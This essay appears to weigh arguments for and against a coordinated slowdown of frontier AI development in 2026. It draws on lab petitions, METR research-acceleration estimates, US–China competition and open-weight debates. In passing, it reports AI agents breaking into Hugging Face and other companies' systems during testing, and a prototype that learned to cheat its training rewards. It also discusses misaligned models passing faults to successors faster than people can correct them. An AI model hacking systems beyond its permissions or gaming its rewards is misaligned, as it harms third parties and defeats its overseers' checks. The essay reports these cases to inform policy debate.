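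### The August call for stronger defences

On August 27 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," the signatories wrote. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and listed hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk.

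The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence almost as urgently as an attack in progress and to repair its most dangerous weaknesses first. They asked governments to fund defence for essential services that lack money and staff, and AI labs to provide access to their models, along with funding, training and hands-on help. These requests address a weakness in the hardening argument, since extra time does little for a hospital with nobody to install the patches. But the signatories named no sums or deadlines.

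The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow AI development. They agreed with Altman that attack skills were growing quickly and that defences were inadequate, but they wrote that the worldwide advance in cyber capabilities "can be a net positive" and called for faster defence. Many of them had commercial reasons to prefer that remedy, since AI labs would lose business in a slowdown and security companies would gain from more spending. Those interests do not make the remedy wrong, and it is compatible with pacing. But the signatories' position shows that people can accept the danger without accepting Altman's conclusion.

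A stronger reason to resist a slowdown is that defenders need the best models too. In June, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Security experts objected that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders", in a letter quoted in ChatAI's *Cybersecurity Experts Warn Anthropic AI Ban Could Weaken U.S. Defenses*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to the security company Fluid Attacks, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours slowing down when safety requires it, but grants that faster development could produce systems to defend critical infrastructure, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026).

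Giving defenders early access answers the complaint about models that already exist, but not about models that a slowdown would prevent or postpone. How much defenders would lose without those models depends on what the models could do. If they mainly found more flaws, defenders would lose little for now, because people cannot repair all the flaws they already know about. If they could reliably write, test and install patches, a slowdown would hold back the repairs it was meant to allow time for.

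Some of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos to write patches. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now an investor, told Reuters that AI was a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was still not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If Cappos is right, stronger models will for now help attackers more than defenders, unless defenders get them first.

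### Hurried repairs and the November outages

Repairs can also cause damage. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and an internal network at the National Security Agency. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

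Officials have directly linked only the NSA outage to urgent security repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI was not the cause, but did not say what the fix was for.

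The wider case is circumstantial but plausible. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, some cybersecurity experts and US officials thought the rush to patch was probably a major factor in the outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief at a security company, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

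These failures are evidence against any plan that treats every quick repair as a gain. They are weaker evidence against Altman's suggestion, because organisations skip tests when they fear that attackers will reach a flaw first. More time would let them test properly, if they had it before the flaw became public. Once an alert has gone out, attackers can use the models they already have, so slowing development of the next model does not help a company that must patch that night. The delay would also have to be longer than the time needed to write the patches, to allow for testing and undoing mistakes.

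### Dangers that patches do not fix

Repairing software protects people from attacks by humans or AI, but it does not change what a model tries to do. Better defences might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, though the agents would still have been willing to break in. Misaligned models could also cause harm through systems they have permission to use, where there may be no flaw to patch.

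OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to this problem after July. In a September essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Altman told Axios the same month that he suspected the pace would from then on depend on progress in alignment and safety. That progress is separate from progress in strengthening society's defences. Hospitals might finish repairing their software before labs could control their models, or the reverse, so a slowdown that ended when the software was safe could end too early.

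The argument applies even less well to job losses, because a software patch doesn't help a worker whose employer replaces them with AI. Slower development could give governments time to arrange retraining or income support, but repair times are not evidence of whether governments would use it. The employees' July petition also covered more than software repair. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, they wanted the option to "buy time" for security measures, stronger oversight and dealing with emerging risks, and they were also worried about AI speeding up its own development.

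## The lab employees' case for a government-backed way to slow down

The employees behind the July 28 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, were most worried that AI systems would take over the work of building better AI systems, and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to control. Better-defended software would not prevent this.

### What the employees asked for

Mowshowitz endorses their statement of about 150 words and reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may therefore need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country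 from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together.

The employees asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for any rule that would bind a company, or for any company to slow down now. Semafor nevertheless described the request as a call for regulation, and CBS News described it as a call for tighter regulation.

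They also did not say what the tools would be, what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or who would decide. They presented no evidence that automation was close. The only existing policy they mentioned was work "to monitor frontier model releases", which Mowshowitz reads as an attempt to win over the White House by building on something it was already doing. Monitoring releases is an awkward fit, because a lab can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it.

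### Who signed

The list had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy made that evening, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it.

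Many of the lab employees run the research that worried them. Besides Dario Amodei, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

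The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce. Andrew Trask estimated from LinkedIn headcounts that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are weak evidence of what the other employees thought, because some may have disagreed with the petition and others may not have seen it on the first day.

Many of the signatories had their employers' support. Nearly half worked for Amodei at Anthropic, which endorsed the statement, as did OpenAI. Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly took the opposite position from his employees who signed.

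### How AI research could outrun its own safety checks

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees' worry combines two problems. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so each generation can take less time to build than the last. The other is misalignment. Recursive self-improvement would give labs less time than they have had so far to study a model's faults before the next model replaces it.

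Suppose a lab takes six months to build a new model, its safety team needs three months to find and correct a serious fault, and each model does enough of the research to cut the next development time by a third. The first new model is ready after six months, the second four months later, and the third about 2.7 months after that. The safety team is still working on the second model when the third is finished, so a faulty model has helped to build the third.

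The example is impossible if taken literally, because the intervals of 6, 4, 2.7 months and so on add up to 18 months, and the lab would have to build infinitely many generations in that time. Something would stop the intervals from shrinking, such as a shortage of chips or the time it takes to run an experiment. But the employees' argument requires only that the intervals become shorter than the time people need to correct a fault.

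Misalignment makes this worse because a model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. OpenAI's prototype learned to cheat partly because its training had rewarded cheating. If a model with that habit wrote the next model's training tasks and scoring rules, it might leave the same loopholes open, and the people checking its work would have less time to notice them. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that today's rare misalignment could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less well understood "until we lose control". They also describe a better outcome, in which aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development themselves.

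Testing may not show which outcome is coming. Xerxes Dotiwalla, a signatory at Google, wrote that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet check whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters".

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the safety team never gets faster, because AI can speed up safety research too. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written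 the scoring rules.

So the danger depends on whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. There is reason to fear it will, because agents do best on tasks with a clear score, and a model's speed or accuracy is easier to score than its honesty in untested situations. But if AI does make safety researchers much more productive, they could get more done in each month of delay than before. That would strengthen the case for a slowdown, provided they could keep using the best existing models.

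### Anthropic's evidence and its call for a way to pause

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had already estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The June paper set out the company's evidence. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

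Anthropic says the eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of research, and the parts that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project is finished about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the project would be finished only five times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into it, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

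Estimates of the real gain vary. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, eight times as much code implies that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

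Claude's progress was greatest on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The evidence on judgement is much weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People still choose which problems to study and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark argue that research could speed up a great deal even if models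 never acquire good judgement, because most progress in AI comes from incremental work, which a lab can largely automate.

From this they conclude that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models. Fortune (2026) overstated Anthropic's position when it reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Such a pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree beforehand on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic also admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

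Axios called Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for such a mechanism. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* criticized the company for giving few specifics. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to promote its models' abilities. Since almost all the internal data came from Anthropic, an outside check was more useful than more figures from the company.

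### What METR and OpenAI have measured since

METR carried out that check over 11 weeks between August and October. Its researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

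According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. The overall estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

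The assessment is strong evidence that AI was already speeding up research at one frontier lab, but weaker evidence that the speed-up will compound, as the employees feared. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgment about bottlenecks, on which the forecast depends. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

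Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July, two weeks before the petition, posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what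 it had seen from current ones.

OpenAI's figures show that its automation of research is uneven. On September 6, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In more detailed measurements, published under the same main title on November 18, OpenAI reported that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents still fail at will increasingly limit the speed of research.

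OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It hopes that such a system will help solve alignment, but adds that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

### How the argument differs from Altman's

Altman wanted time for society to strengthen its defences. Stronger defences would not help a lab understand a model that is building its own successor, so the employees' main reason for a slowdown would remain.

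The two arguments also support slowing different things. The restricted release of Mythos Preview kept a finished model away from attackers, but Anthropic's own researchers were already using it in March, weeks before the announcement, and reporting large gains in output. Brandon Houghton, a signatory at OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier". A slowdown would have to cover research inside the labs to address the employees' worry.

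A government-backed slowdown would also take earlier preparation than a delay by one company, which can hold back a model after building and testing it. Once AI systems do most of the research, several generations of models might come out during a year of negotiations. Anthropic pointed out that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind arms control treaties. The employees therefore wanted work on the tools for a slowdown to begin before anyone had agreed that one was necessary.

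The arguments overlap. Altman was also concerned about the speed of progress itself. OpenAI's endorsement, which cited accelerating model development, is closer to the employees' view than to his remark about hardening. Anthropic said in its endorsement that pacing would let society prepare. One slowdown could serve both purposes, but people who agreed to it for different reasons would probably disagree about when to end it.

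### From keeping the option to slowing the race

The signatories disagreed about how urgent this was. Seventy of the first 1,134 left public comments. The comments show the range of opinion, but not how many signatories held each view.

Some signatories wanted only the option to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president whose evaluation work includes CyberGym and ExploitGym, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to slow down could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

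Others wanted a slowdown soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Pachocki's September essay, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covered, came closer to this group's view.

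They also disagreed about the government's role. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the tools but insisted that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing less research.

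### The objection that the text is too vague

People with such different aims could sign the same statement because it committed them to little. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that the ability to pace the frontier needed a much clearer definition. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, welcomed the statement as progress but thought the signatories had played down the danger. He complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their sandboxes, while a signatory could mean machines that wipe out humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

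Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but defended the employees' choice. He wrote that the ambiguity was deliberate and that they would have lost many signatures by using the word "stop". The statement separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, so that people can support preparing without first agreeing on how great the danger is. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, similarly argued that it would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

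This is a good defence of the statement as a first step, since people can build an emergency brake before they agree on when to use it. But the main criticism is still correct, because no signatory promised to slow down even if the tools existed. Anthropic's June statement was firmer because it named conditions under which the company expected to pause, while OpenAI's endorsement offered only to help develop the tools. The employees also postponed their hardest disagreement. Gao and Moore can both support research into verification, but they might give opposite advice once the tools are ready, particularly if China has not agreed to use them.

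Readers of Mowshowitz's newsletter disagreed about whether such a statement could influence Washington. One argued that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and that the US government was unlikely to give international bodies control over an important military technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack the expertise to judge what matters, and that credible public warnings help them justify acting.

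## The case against slowing down

The employees needed the US government's support. On July 29, the day after they published their petition, President Trump told the Daily Signal, "We're looking at controls," according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (2026). But he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". Other opponents of a slowdown worry more about who would control it or about the benefits it would delay, and some think better containment would be enough.

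### Competition with China

Trump said that AI was bigger than the internet and that whoever wins with it is "going to win". If so, coming second could be a lasting loss. If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not, the danger would remain, because the same capabilities would arrive a little later in models the US government has no power over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this reasoning to security in November, saying American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

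Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) reports that in May, Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony because he feared it could weaken America's advantage. Yet his administration suspended access to two Anthropic models in June. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model, and OpenAI agreed. Trump was evidently willing to accept some delay as long as the United States stayed ahead, so the size of its lead matters a great deal.

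The American lead over China looked small that month. On July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It promised to release the weights on July 27, which would make K3 the largest open-weight model. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in some areas, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 just behind the top American models, and K3 beat them on a public leaderboard for designing web pages. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

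### How far ahead the United States is

On July 29 Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", as he had in January. In *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, Tuquero (2026) rated the January claim half-true, because experts put the lead in models at a few months, though the lead in chips was much larger.

Measurements of the models still differ. The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese companies lead, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. By contrast, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*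 (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China's models in August as level with those of the United States and its allies.

These comparisons may understate the American lead because they mostly cover released models. According to Axios, when K3 appeared, OpenAI already had an internal version of Astra, which the company credited with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics.

If such a lead is four months, and American labs work at half speed while Chinese labs keep their present pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after eight months. A nine-month lead would last eighteen months. If American labs stop completely, the lead lasts only four or nine months. A short delay would therefore leave the United States ahead, but a slowdown of several years would not, unless China slowed down too.

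The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs can keep their pace without newer American models to learn from. Some of their progress may depend on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic wants the government to stop large-scale distillation of its models for this reason. To the extent that Chinese labs rely on distillation, slower progress by American labs would slow them too.

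The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

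Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

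Opponents can reply that K3 came close to the frontier despite this shortage. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in mid-November.

Catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, because the leader has already shown what works. If AI agents do more of the research, as the employees expected, computing power will also limit how many agents a lab can run. So China would find it easier to catch up during an American slowdown than to pull ahead. This weakens the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, though an opponent of slowing down might reasonably not want to count on China failing to pull ahead.

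China's government also may not be running the race that Trump describes. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. This makes Beijing less likely to use an American slowdown to race for superintelligence, but it does not show what Chinese companies would do, and the government could change its goal if the technology came within reach.

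The best reply to the argument about China is that the petition asked for an international effort, and neither Altman nor the employees proposed that the United States slow down alone. It is harder to say whether China would join.

### What came of the US–China talks

When Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's account and *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, both describe these two steps. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

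Neither government explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

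Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

None of these announced terms limits how fast either country may develop AI. They do disprove the strongest version of the opponents' claim, that the two countries cannot agree on anything about AI while they compete. But neither side gives up any capability by promising to warn the other about an accident, and the military pledge lets both build whatever models they like. A slowdown would require a much larger sacrifice. Bessent described the military agreement as having "nothing to do with competition", which suggests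 that the administration accepted it partly because it did not restrict the race.

### Zuckerberg and the concentration of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal on July 28, the same day as the petition and Altman's interview. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he argued that superintelligence would exist in any case and that the important question was who would have access to it. He wanted everyone to have it as a personal tool, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

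Zuckerberg feared that a few institutions would control AI and decide what was good for everyone else. He argued that people disagree about what makes a good life, and that democracy and markets let them pursue different answers. In his view, a small group of experts or an AI system should not choose for them. Semafor reported that he also said he was surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom".

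He thought wide access would help cybersecurity, because open-source software had become safer when many people could inspect and repair it. But for biological threats, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. By making that exception, he conceded that some capabilities are too dangerous to release widely and leave to a balance of power. His disagreement with people who want limits is therefore partly about which capabilities are that dangerous.

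His argument is much stronger against restricting access than against slowing development. A government could slow the training of stronger models and still let everyone use the existing ones. A slowdown at the frontier could spread power more evenly, since companies and universities with less money would have time to catch up. Without a slowdown, frontier labs can use their best models internally while the public waits for a release.

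The objection is harder to answer when it concerns enforcement. Somebody would have to decide which training runs could go ahead, and any government, and any company with influence over it, would value that power. A limit could also protect the leading companies from new rivals, a form of the regulatory capture Altman has warned against. Public criteria, judicial review and an expiry date would reduce this danger, but an emergency power over such an important technology would still be tempting to misuse.

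Zuckerberg expanded his case in a 6,500-word essay on August 10, days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The timing was awkward, but the incident does not refute his argument. Meta's business is a more serious problem for it. The company once published its Llama models for anyone to download, but it has since prioritized closed models that it charges people to use, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. Someone whose personal superintelligence runs on Meta's servers has access only on Meta's terms, so publishing the model weights would come closer to the balance of power that Zuckerberg described.

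### The open-weight letter

Four days before the op-ed, an open letter on published weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter followed reports of a renewed push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models.

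The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* remarked that the three absent companies sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI signed later, as Willison (2026) confirmed on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*, and so did Google. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had still not signed.

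OpenAI had therefore endorsed both the petition for tools to slow AI and a letter against restricting open models. The two are compatible as written. The letter concerns who may download and modify a model and does not mention a slowdown. Companies could publish every model they train and still train new ones more slowly.

In practice they conflict over models that have already been released. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. If a government later decided that a published model was too dangerous, it could not recall the copies. An agreement to pace frontier development would need a rule for publishing weights, and the letter's supporters might see that rule as one of the premature restrictions they opposed.

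The July attack supports part of the case made by the letter's signatories. They wrote that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". OpenAI's prototype was a closed model, and OpenAI itself missed the failure for days. Hugging Face then needed an open-weight Chinese model to investigate. The same agents had also hacked a customer of Modal, another signatory.

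But open models also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model from the same Chinese family that Hugging Face had used. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Anthropic's position lies between the letter's and a ban on open-weight models. On July 27 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, and the company said it had never advocated a ban. These measures would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, so people who distrust Anthropic's motives can find a commercial interest in them. A commercial interest can be found in the letter too, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models.

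### What a delay would cost

Zuckerberg argued that past technologies had brought prosperity, health and freedom despite early fears, and that AI would do the same. If he is right, each month of delay harms people, including patients who die before a treatment that would have saved them is developed. This harm is hard to see because nobody can identify those patients.

Suppose AI research will lead to a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delays the drug by six months, about 50,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. A supporter of the slowdown has to show that it prevents at least as much harm. A half-percentage-point cut in the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people would be enough, because it also saves 50,000 lives on average. Nobody knows the real figures, but a small reduction in a very large risk can outweigh a large and certain loss of life, and supporters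 should count the harm that delay causes.

The example probably overstates the medical harm of a given delay. After a drug is discovered, clinical trials take years whether or not a better model exists. Researchers could also keep using current models during a slowdown, so it would postpone only the discoveries that need stronger ones. However, the mathematical results from OpenAI's internal version of Astra suggest that new models can produce results that earlier ones could not. A long slowdown would also do more harm than a short one because scientists build on each other's discoveries.

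In July, roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth depended on "those same equities", Axios reported. That phrase could mean AI-related shares or all shares. If AI-related shares fell by 30%, the market would lose about 12% directly. Americans would lose about 10% of their wealth if the phrase means AI-related shares, and about 4% if it means all shares.

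Even the smaller loss would hurt many people who do not think of themselves as investors, including those whose pensions hold these shares. Households that feel poorer spend less, and companies that cancel data centres stop hiring builders and buying equipment.

A fall in share prices is a poor measure of the harm a slowdown would do to society. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect from one company, and a company can lose profits without society losing anything of equal value. For example, the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, added to a sell-off in technology shares, with the Nasdaq index falling 1.4% on the Friday after the launch, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Investors lost money because customers might get a similar product more cheaply. That was good news for businesses, which were already questioning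 what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2026).

The same example shows that refusing to slow down would not protect investors, since a strong competitor can also bring prices down. A slowdown would not necessarily destroy the value of existing data centres either, because people would still pay to use current models. The companies most at risk are those that have borrowed or committed money expecting much better models soon. Their losses could spread to lenders and workers, and a government planning a slowdown would have to prepare for that. But the amount of money at stake should not decide whether the technology is safe enough to continue at full speed.

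### Containment and testing instead of a slowdown

Some people who took the July incident seriously asked for other remedies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' full activity logs and give Hugging Face's community $100 million worth of computing power to build defences (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body on July 14, before OpenAI's disclosure. It would be funded by the industry, overseen by the federal government, and would test frontier models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding.

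These measures have an advantage over a general slowdown because they target particular failures and let careful companies continue. Ordinary precautions could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so opponents can fairly argue that slowing every lab because one ran an unmonitored test punishes the wrong people.

Testing before release would not have been enough to prevent the attack, though, because it happened during such a test. A standards body would need authority over what happens inside a lab, including how it runs dangerous tests, as well as over finished products. OpenAI was not the only lab whose models broke into real systems during testing.

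Strict containment could also turn into a slowdown, since a lab would have to wait whenever its models improved faster than its sandboxes. Supporters of strict containment and supporters of pacing would then disagree only about whether to slow down before a specific safeguard has failed. Containment also does little to address the employees' main worry, that faulty models will help build their successors.

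### What would change an opponent's mind

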